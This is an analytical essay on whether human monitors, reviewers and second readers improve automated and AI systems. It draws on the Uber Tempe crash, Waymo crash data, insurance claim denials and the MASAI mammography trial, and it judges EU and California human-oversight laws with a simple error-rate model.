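In 2016 EASA softened its advice to keep two people in the cockpit at all times and let each airline weigh the risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the practice in 2017, arguing that it added risk without improving safety. Murder-suicides by airline pilots are too rare for accident records to show whether the practice prevented any.

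Single-pilot cruise would raise the same problem. If a flight attendant checked on the lone pilot every 15 minutes, the crew would open the cockpit door about ten times during a 150-minute rest.

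## What people add when they watch or check an AI system

Unlike a pilot who checks another pilot, a person assigned to an AI system checks software. A monitor watches the system work and takes over when it goes wrong. A reviewer approves or overturns a decision the system has already made, such as a rejected insurance claim. A second reader examines the same case as the system and judges it separately. Researchers have tested second readers in a large randomized trial, while much of what we know about monitors comes from crashes.

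### The operator in the Uber test car

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of it looking down toward the phone. The last seconds went like this:

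- **5.6 seconds before impact.** The car's sensors detected the woman about 350 feet ahead. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and it dropped her earlier positions at each change, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.
- **3.9 seconds.** The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have had the woman in view. The operator was looking down.
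- **1.2 seconds.** The software determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed it to hold off hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take control.
- **About 1 second.** The operator looked up.
- **0.02 seconds.** She began to steer. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding, which was enough time to prevent the crash. The one-second pause could only help an operator who had already seen the danger, because reacting to a sudden hazard takes a person most of a second or longer. A person monitoring such a system has to notice the hazard without help from the software, at the moment when the software has misread it.

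About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber had the driver do the recording instead, on a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars. The investigators thought this removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the video. In the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones. It fired nine and retrained the other nine.

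Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but independent track tests supported the finding. The car's standard braking system would probably have prevented the crash, which was the human monitor's job.

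The operator had driven this route in self-driving mode 73 times, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing a machine's failures as the failures become rarer. It calls the result automation complacency, which means not watching a system closely enough because it usually works. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that the loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many uneventful trips and that the investigators blamed the wrong party. The operator chose to watch a show, which goes well beyond letting one's mind wander. But Uber had already caught 18 people on their phones, so it had good reason to expect that it would happen again.

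When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. Like the locomotive alerter, the camera can detect that a driver is inattentive but not that the driver has misread what is ahead.

### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

Some companies now run taxis without a monitor. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. Most figures on its safety depend on information Waymo supplies.

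The best outside analysis is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. It uses the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government. Companies have had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22 percent of the 736 reported. Waymo had 64 of these with nobody driving, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

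Chance can't explain that gap, because with 64 crashes the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles, still far below the human rate. But sorting the crashes involved judgment, and the results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

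Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles, 82 percent fewer than its human benchmark of 3.77. The company raised the benchmark to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

| Fleet | Who produced the data | Distance | Result |
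|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2021–2024 | IIHS, from federal crash reports and Waymo's mileage | About 50 million miles, no driver | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Waymo, from federal crash reports and its own mileage | 271.3 million miles, no driver | 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark |
| Tesla in Austin, first eight months | Tesla's crash reports, with estimated mileage | About 800,000 miles, launched with monitors on board | 14 crashes of any severity |

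Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) compared the 14 crashes with an average of one per 500,000 miles for American drivers and concluded that Tesla's cars crashed about eight times as often. That comparison is unfair to Tesla, because Tesla's count includes minor bumps that drivers seldom report. If only 22 percent of the 14 were police-reportable, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla's rate would be about 3.9 per million miles, close to the human rate. If half were, it would be about 8.8, or twice the human rate. The federal government raised its reporting threshold in 2025, so the true share is probably above 22 percent. The numbers are small, but in either case there is no sign that the monitors made these taxis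 safer than Waymo's, which had none.

None of this measures what a monitor would add to a Waymo car. Measuring that would require crash rates for the same cars with and without a monitor, and companies do not have to report how many miles they drive with a person supervising. The driverless figures suggest that a monitor would have little to do. At 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or about one every 780,000 miles, a full-time monitor covering 30,000 miles a year would see one about every 26 years and could not prevent all of them.

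A driver also does things that crash rates don't measure. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. A passenger may fall ill or need to get away from someone on the curb. Accident rates also leave out the conductor's work after a rail accident. But a human driver can also endanger a passenger, so these cases do not clearly favor having a driver.

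### Approving or overturning a machine's decision

Michigan offers an unusual comparison of benefit decisions made with and without human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used software to detect benefit fraud, and after lawsuits it reviewed the cases. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reported that the software had decided 40,195 cases alone and that 85 percent of its fraud findings were wrong. In another 22,589 cases, a person had been involved to some degree, and 44 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so staff may have handled the clearer ones. Even if human involvement accounts for the whole difference, close to 10,000 false accusations still got through.

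Reviewers cannot catch much if they have no time to look. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described software that flagged claims for tests that were not on an approved list for the diagnosis. Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna answered that the tool was simple and sped up payments to doctors.

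A high approval rate is harder to interpret. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before running many commands, and *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless and right to approve. Anthropic still worried that users had stopped reading them, and it built a second AI system to screen the commands instead. The 93 percent figure doesn't show whether that worry was justified, because it doesn't separate careful approvals from careless ones.

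What matters is how many errors remain after the review. Suppose the machine gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share *w* of the machine's correct decisions. The share of wrong decisions after the review is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

and the review helps only if ec is larger than (1 − e)w. If the machine is wrong in 5 percent of cases and the reviewer catches half of those, the reviewer does more good than harm as long as he wrongly overturns fewer than 2.6 percent of the correct decisions. If the machine is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, the limit falls to 0.5 percent. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from helpful to harmful as the machine improves.

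Experiments up to 2023 fit this pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone but did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were largest in decision tasks, and the combination beat both where people were better than the AI to begin with. Those experiments used much weaker systems than current ones, so the average loss is now mainly of historical interest, but the reason for it applies even more strongly when the AI is better than the person.

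A newer trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), tested how doctors respond to wrong advice from a chatbot. It gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and 75 minutes, or over 12 minutes per case. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its answers. Half saw correct advice on every case, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The physicians who saw only correct advice scored 84.9 percent, and those who saw the errors scored 73.3 percent. Training and time did not protect them against automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine says without checking it enough. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians who got bad advice would have done better with no advice.

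### A second reader for mammograms

In many European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, since either may overlook a small tumor. Breast radiologists are scarce, and a Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether software could take over most of the second reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, about 106,000 women at four sites were assigned at random to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the other group, each examination went through these steps:

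1. The software gave the examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, which came to 7.2 percent of the total.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start, but was told to look at the images first and only then switch on the software's marks around suspicious spots.
4. The radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, or sent a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

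*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports the final results. These add interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and include those that screening missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

| Outcome | AI, usually with one radiologist | Two radiologists |
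|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI procedure found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The drop in interval cancers could easily be chance, since the ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed only to show that interval cancers did not rise by more than 20 percent, and the interval's upper limit, an 18 percent rise, just meets that.

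The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screening rounds. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumors, so most of the other 65 were probably cancers that ordinary screening would have found in a later round. Some may have been tumors that would never have caused harm. Finding a dangerous tumor two years earlier is valuable, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, the ones most likely to be harmless. But only later screening rounds can show how many of the 65 were found early and how many would never have caused harm. Counting them also raises the share of cancers found at screening, so the improvement from 73.8 to 80.5 percent may overstate how many dangerous cancers the procedure caught.

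The trial compared software plus one radiologist with two radiologists, so it does not show that one radiologist is enough without the software, or that the remaining radiologist is dispensable. The software took the place of the second radiologist, much as the dead-man control took over one of the fireman's duties. It marked 1.2 percent of examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9 percent of them. Recalling them all would have brought back about 400 more women for tests, most of them presumably healthy, so the radiologists seem to have been right to overrule most of these warnings.

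Other arrangements gave smaller gains. In an earlier Swedish study of 55,581 women, the software and the radiologists read each image separately, and the radiologists did not see the software's results until they met to discuss suspicious cases. The software with one radiologist found about 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did. AuntMinnie reported that the software alone also did about as well as two radiologists, but that result still depended on people because radiologists decided at the meeting which women to recall. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from different software and from letting radiologists use the scores and marks while reading.

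### Why the radiologists did better than the safety operator

Radiologists regularly encounter the cancers they are looking for. Most of those in the trial read more than 5,000 examinations a year, which at five cancers per 1,000 comes to about 25 cancers a year, or one every two weeks. A monitor in a driverless taxi might wait 26 years for a crash. Radiologists also learn from follow-up tests whether they were right. Their job is still hard, because they read hundreds of images a week and nearly all of them are normal.

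MASAI's readers also formed their own opinion before they saw the software's marks. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) shows how wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists who see them from the start. In the study, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms shown with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45 percent when it was wrong. For the inexperienced ones, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. MASAI's readers could still have been biased, since they knew the risk score from the beginning and may have looked less carefully at images with a low one. The interval cancers suggest that this did little harm overall.

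Time and authority also mattered. A radiologist could dismiss a mark, take longer over an image, ask for a meeting, or recall a woman the software had rated low-risk. Cigna's doctors had the authority to refuse a denial but spent about a second on each. Uber's operator had full authority over the car, but using it takes a few seconds of attention, and she was inattentive.

### What happens to a doctor's own skill

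If people are valuable because they can judge a case without the machine, they need to keep that skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who get used to AI in colonoscopy become worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

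According to The Decoder, researchers looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI, some before the centers adopted AI and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the adoption and in 22.4 percent after. HMP Global Learning Network gives a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, which remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex. Two of the researchers, Budzyń and Romańczyk, told The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most because every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

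The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed over the same months, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the decline. It also tested only one AI system. But the decline was large and appeared in most of the doctors, and the study is the most direct evidence so far that regular use of AI can weaken professionals' existing ability to work without it.

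MASAI could not have detected this. Before each session its radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so they kept reading without AI about half the time. Radiologists at a hospital that adopted the procedure for every woman would lose that practice. Similarly, when the railroads removed the fireman, they found that they had also stopped training engineers. The loss of skill matters when the software fails or when the hospital is counting on the radiologist for an independent opinion. It does no harm while the software works, since patients then get the benefit of both the software and the radiologist. Regular sessions without AI would be one way to keep the skill, though patients in those sessions would get somewhat worse results.

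### Accountability and appeal

Someone who favors human reviewers can accept all of these numbers and still object that they measure the wrong thing. An error rate doesn't show whether anyone has to explain a wrong decision, or whether the person affected can reach someone with the power to change it. Michigan's software accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and the state took money from wages and tax refunds. Even with the same number of errors, those people would have been better off if they could have shown their records to an official who could reverse the finding.

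Accountability is a benefit only if it falls on someone who could have prevented the harm. Otherwise, a company that puts a person beside its system may get someone to blame without much of a safeguard. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was responsible for watching the road, but she had no say in the decisions to remove the second operator, turn off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking or leave the camera video unwatched.

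The case for appeals is better. KFF, an American health policy organization, found that private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those, or about 306,000. The figures cover all denials, whether or not software had a part in them. Someone deciding an appeal usually gets new information, such as a letter from the patient's doctor, which a reviewer signing off on a list does not. They also look only at disputed cases, which avoids much of the problem of rare errors. But appeals correct only the errors that somebody contests, and nobody appealed the other 2.8 million denials. A smaller share of those were probably wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

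## How to judge a law that requires a person in an AI system

Few people appeal, so lawmakers have also required someone to watch AI systems or to approve their decisions before they take effect. The railroad and airline disputes suggest six steps for judging such a law:

1. Name the duties the person is there to perform.
2. Ask whether another person or a device could do each one.
3. Check that the person has the time, information, skill and authority to do them.
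4. Decide beforehand what measurement would show that the person makes a difference.
5. Set the test for an exemption, and settle who has to meet it.
6. Plan for the workers in case the post ends.

The European Union's AI Act, a California law on health insurance and a California bill on self-driving trucks have very different strengths when judged this way.

### Three requirements and their status in late 2026

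The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organizations that use them, which the Act calls deployers, to "assign human oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support those people.

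Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers said they did this because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

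Supporters of human oversight want it to catch risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that remain after a developer has taken every other precaution. Raposo (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026) objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the 2026 changes only delayed the problem.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which is already in force, an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide what is medically necessary, and must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

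Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the California law, said that insurers nationwide had denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers had appealed fewer than 0.2 percent of them, according to the West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). That is at most about 98,000 appeals, so a check before denial covers many people who would never appeal. The California Medical Association, which represents the state's doctors, sponsored the bill. Its *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) argued that AI should not have the final say in treating patients. The association's members also have an interest in the law because insurers refuse their requests.

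The case against requiring a person is speed and cost. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reported that federal officials defend a trial of AI for approving certain Medicare services by saying that prior approval reduces fraud and contains spending, while doctors and patients complain of errors and delays. The Trump administration also argues that a patchwork of state AI laws hurts American competitiveness, and it has asked Congress to override those it considers cumbersome, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, but the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* notes that an executive order cannot cancel a state law. States have kept legislating,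 and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven with new rules on AI in coverage decisions this year, most of them effective on 1 January 2027.

The truck requirement never became law. California's Assembly Bill 316 would have required a "human safety operator physically present" in self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more on public roads. The legislature passed it by wide margins in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September because he thought state regulators already had enough authority over the trucks. He vetoed a similar bill a year later.

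The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, backed the bill to protect other road users and drivers' jobs. The head of the California Labor Federation estimated that removing drivers would eliminate about a quarter of a million jobs in the state. Opponents, including the governor's business office, warned that companies would take their testing and investment elsewhere. The industry also argues that software does not get tired or drunk. Companies would have to pay the operator's wage, and they might also lose driving time. Federal rules limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving after 10 hours off duty, so if those limits applied to the operator, a truck that could otherwise run around the clock would stand idle about half the time.

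### Name the duties

A law can require a person to be present, to be able to take a particular action, or to take it. Only an action leaves evidence that an inspector can look for afterward.

The truck bill's central sentence required a person to be present, and a case in Texas had already shown how little that can mean. In spring 2025 Aurora began running trucks between Dallas and Houston with nobody on board. Within weeks the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained some prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but announced that this observer would not drive and that its software would still pull the truck over if something went wrong. The observer had no safety duty if Aurora was right about its software, but if PACCAR was right to worry, the observer should have had a defined duty, such as watching for a fault in the prototype parts and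 braking.

Article 14 mostly lists abilities. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. A bank could give an employee all of these abilities without the employee ever looking at a rejected loan. The article requires people to examine a given decision in only one case. When police or others use a system to identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and an inspector can ask who those people were and when they looked.

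The California insurance law also names an action and ties it to the refusal of care, which occurs thousands of times a year. But the law is not quite clear about approvals. One sentence bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care. The next reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, which read literally would include a decision to approve. An older part of the same statute allows ordinary staff to approve requests. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats both sentences without reconciling them. This matters because doctors would have less time for denials if they had to read every routine approval.

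If nobody can describe what the required person did on an ordinary day, probably neither the law nor the job gave that person a duty.

### Ask who or what else could do each duty

For a self-driving truck, the person's possible duties and substitutes look like this:

| Duty | Possible substitute | What could go wrong with the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road and steering | The driving software | The software misreads the road, as Uber's did in Tempe |
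| Stopping if the software fails | A separate backup system that pulls the truck over | The fault disables the backup too |
| Checking the load early in the trip and at intervals | Staff at depots along the route | Nobody is near when a strap loosens between depots |
| Setting out warning triangles within ten minutes of a roadside stop | Flashing lights on the cab, which Aurora has proposed | Traffic behind a bend sees the lights too late |
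| Helping people after a crash | A remote operator who calls an ambulance | Nobody on the spot can pull anyone out |

The table gives weak support for a rule covering every truck. Depots can check loads on short routes, and engineering tests can assess backup brakes. But the table shows no real substitute for the last duty, helping at crashes, which truck drivers do sometimes do. Supporters of the bill could fairly ask what that help is worth. A legislator who wanted it would have to compare the cost of an operator in every truck with the cost of more ambulances.

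Comparing the required person with substitutes can also show that the person is the wrong choice for the job. Suppose a hiring program slowly starts rejecting more older applicants. A recruiter who sees 40 files a week will not notice, because each rejection looks reasonable by itself, but an analyst who compares rejection rates by age across thousands of files will. Article 14 allows this kind of check, because it accepts measures built into the system, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 26 still requires the deployer to assign people, but one of them could be the analyst.

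For denials of care, the obvious substitute is an independent doctor who reviews the case afterward. Federal law already gives privately insured patients this option, called external review, but they have to ask for it. The California lawmakers therefore had a good reason to also require a professional's involvement before a denial.

Two mistakes are easy to make at this step. Defenders treat a duty as essential because a person now does it. This shows when the law ignores a device already on the market that does the same thing. Critics find a substitute for every duty but don't check that all the substitutes will be in place at the same time. The critics' mistake showed on the Canadian railways, where the commission kept adding the fireman's tasks to the head-end trainman's job.

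### Check time, information, skill and authority

The insurance statute covers skill and information well. The reviewer must hold a license, be competent in the clinical issue and consider the patient's own circumstances. State law already provided for licensed professionals to decide these requests before the 2024 amendments, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. But a license had not guaranteed a review, as the Cigna doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial showed. The amendments added a rule against the software deciding and an explicit list of what the professional has to consider.

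The statute's weak point is that it sets no minimum time for the reviewer to spend on a case, though it limits a patient's wait to five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones. A minimum would be crude, because some cases are obvious and an insurer could comply by leaving a file open on the screen. But the duty to review and consider three kinds of information plainly rules out signing after one second, if someone checks.

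The statute gives regulators a way to estimate how long reviews take. When an insurer refuses a request, its letter to the patient's doctor must name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number. A reviewer who spends five minutes per case can finish about 1,800 in a month of 150 working hours. If one name appears on 5,000 letters in such a month, the average review took less than two minutes. Regulators may also inspect the software, fine an insurer for each failure, and, for health plans, treat a willful violation as a crime. KFF describes an earlier federal case against a large claims administrator that had allegedly denied claims automatically and in bulk, without considering each one. The administrator settled and paid into a fund for the patients.

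Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention time. Deployers can also organize their staff as they choose, so a company can assign oversight to a manager who already has a full day's work. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes firms that assume an organizational chart proves compliance. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has ever stopped the system or reversed one of its decisions.

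Under the 2026 amendments, companies also no longer have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy" among their staff, though they still have to help staff understand AI. That is sensible for a low-risk use, such as a bakery's chatbot. Article 26's stricter wording still applies to the overseers of high-risk systems, but it will be hard to enforce until regulators or standards define what competence means for a particular system.

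In a truck, the operator would have a commercial license, a view of the road and full authority over the brakes, but he would lack attention. A law cannot make him pay attention just by requiring him to sit there. A legislator who wanted the operator to improve safety would have to add something like the driver-facing camera that Uber installed after the Tempe crash.

### Decide what to measure before the argument starts

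Both sides in the Arkansas case could choose their starting year after seeing the accident figures, and each picked the one that suited its argument. Lawmakers can prevent this by specifying in the law how its effects will be measured. The calculation is fairly simple when the law requires a person to review decisions.

Suppose a system makes 200,000 decisions a year and gets 1 percent of them wrong, which is 2,000 errors and 198,000 correct decisions. All the numbers here are invented. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each decision catches 30 percent of the errors and wrongly overturns 0.2 percent of the correct decisions:

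- Errors removed: 2,000 × 0.30 = 600
- Errors added: 198,000 × 0.002 = 396
- Time spent: 200,000 × 5 minutes = 16,667 hours, or about nine full-time reviewers

The review reduces errors by 204 a year and takes about 82 hours of work for each error avoided. If a reviewer's hour costs $100, avoiding one error costs about $8,200. That could be worth paying to avoid wrongly refusing a cancer drug, but far too much for a $50 blood test.

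Now suppose the company cuts the review to 20 seconds. The reviewer catches only 5 percent of the errors, which removes 100, and wrongly overturns 0.1 percent of the correct decisions, which adds 198. The company saves more than 15,000 hours a year but ends up with 98 more errors than it would have with no review. It would still comply with a law that required only a human signature.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

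| Case | Errors removed | Errors added | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute review | 600 | 396 | 204 fewer | 16,667 |
| 20-second review | 100 | 198 | 98 more | 1,111 |
| Five minutes, system wrong in 0.5% of cases | 300 | 398 | 98 more | 16,667 |
| Five minutes, system wrong in 2% of cases | 1,200 | 392 | 808 fewer | 16,667 |
| Five minutes, reviewer catches 15% of errors | 300 | 396 | 96 more | 16,667 |
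| Five minutes, reviewer wrongly overturns 0.4% | 600 | 792 | 192 more | 16,667 |
| Five minutes, twice as many decisions | 1,200 | 792 | 408 fewer | 33,333 |
| Five minutes, only on the riskiest 10% of decisions | 360 | 38 | 322 fewer | 1,667 |

Whether the review helps or harms depends on how often the system is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer catches, and how often the reviewer spoils a correct decision. The number of decisions changes only the size of the effect. The time spent on each review affects whether it helps or harms only by changing the reviewer's accuracy. The five-minute review helps only when the system's error rate is above about 0.66 percent, while the 20-second review breaks even at an error rate of nearly 2 percent.

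The last row assumes that the riskiest tenth of the decisions contains 60 percent of the errors. Reviewing only that tenth removes more errors on balance than reviewing everything, in a tenth of the time, because the reviewer sees far fewer correct decisions that they could wrongly change. The Swedish mammography trial applied the same idea by sending only the highest-scoring images to two radiologists. This approach depends on the system identifying its doubtful decisions. If it gave its worst errors low risk scores, the reviewer would not see them.

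Counting every error equally is also a choice. When a system denies medical care, a reviewer who corrects an error gets a patient a treatment he needs, while a reviewer who introduces one usually makes an insurer pay for a treatment the patient didn't need. The 20-second review would do as much good as harm if wrongful denials were about twice as serious as wrongful approvals. Most people would probably say they are, so a legislature could reasonably defend even a hasty review of denials. Such a review would be harder to defend for a system that approves loans or hires, where a wrong reversal directly hurts the applicant.

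Measuring all three inputs would require experts to re-examine tens of thousands of decisions. Checking only the reversals takes far fewer, and it is enough to tell whether the review removes more errors than it adds, because a reviewer changes the number of errors only by overturning decisions. The review reduces errors if more than half of the reversals are right. In the five-minute review, the reviewer overturns 996 decisions a year, and 600 of those reversals, or 60 percent, are right. In the 20-second review, he overturns 298, and 34 percent are right. Independent experts who judged a random sample of about 185 reversals, without knowing which answer came from the software, would have an 80 percent chance of telling 60 percent from an even split. The company would produce that many reversals in ten weeks of five-minute reviews.

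The approval rate would barely differ between the two reviewers, at 99.5 percent for the careful one and 99.85 percent for the hasty one. Checking whether reversals were correct doesn't measure the errors a reviewer let through. To estimate those, a company can plant cases with known mistakes among the real ones. With 500 planted errors, it could measure a 30 percent catch rate to within about four percentage points. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, though, and a reviewer who suspects a test may try harder than usual.

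None of the three texts requires this. The California insurance statute requires insurers to review the tool's "performance, use, and outcomes" periodically, but not to review the doctor who checks it. The AI Act requires deployers to monitor their systems and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. In the example, six months of logs would cover about 500 reversals, which is more than enough, but only if the logs record the person's decision as well as the software's proposal.

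A truck operator's equivalent of a reversal is a takeover, when he grabs the wheel or brakes. Engineers can replay each takeover in a simulator and estimate what the truck would have done by itself. The operator is worth keeping if most takeovers prevented a crash, but he may be adding risk if most interrupted a maneuver that was going fine. The company running the simulation wants to remove the operator, so a regulator would need access to the raw recordings.

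### Set the test for an exemption and who must meet it

California's Assembly Bill 316 included a way to end its requirement for a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. The state's motor vehicle department would have had to report on the trucks' safety and on trucking jobs, no earlier than 2029, and could not have licensed driverless operation until at least a year after that. This was better than an open-ended requirement, but the state could not have collected its own crash figures for driverless trucks before deciding whether to allow them. It would have had to rely on takeover records or on figures from states like Texas. A small supervised trial on a few routes would have produced better evidence.

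Which accidents are counted matters as much. American trucks have roughly one fatal crash per 60 million miles. A company would need about 180 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that driverless trucks are no worse. A fleet of 300 trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year would take six years to cover that distance. A legislature that demands proof from fatal crashes is in effect keeping the operator for years, whatever it believes about the technology. Crashes serious enough for a police report are much more frequent, so counting them would produce a result sooner.

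The insurance statute has no test that would allow software to refuse care, even if an insurer proved the software more accurate than doctors. This is defensible if the purpose is to give patients a person to hold responsible, since better software does not provide one. It makes less sense if the purpose is accuracy. The statute's supporters argued for both purposes.

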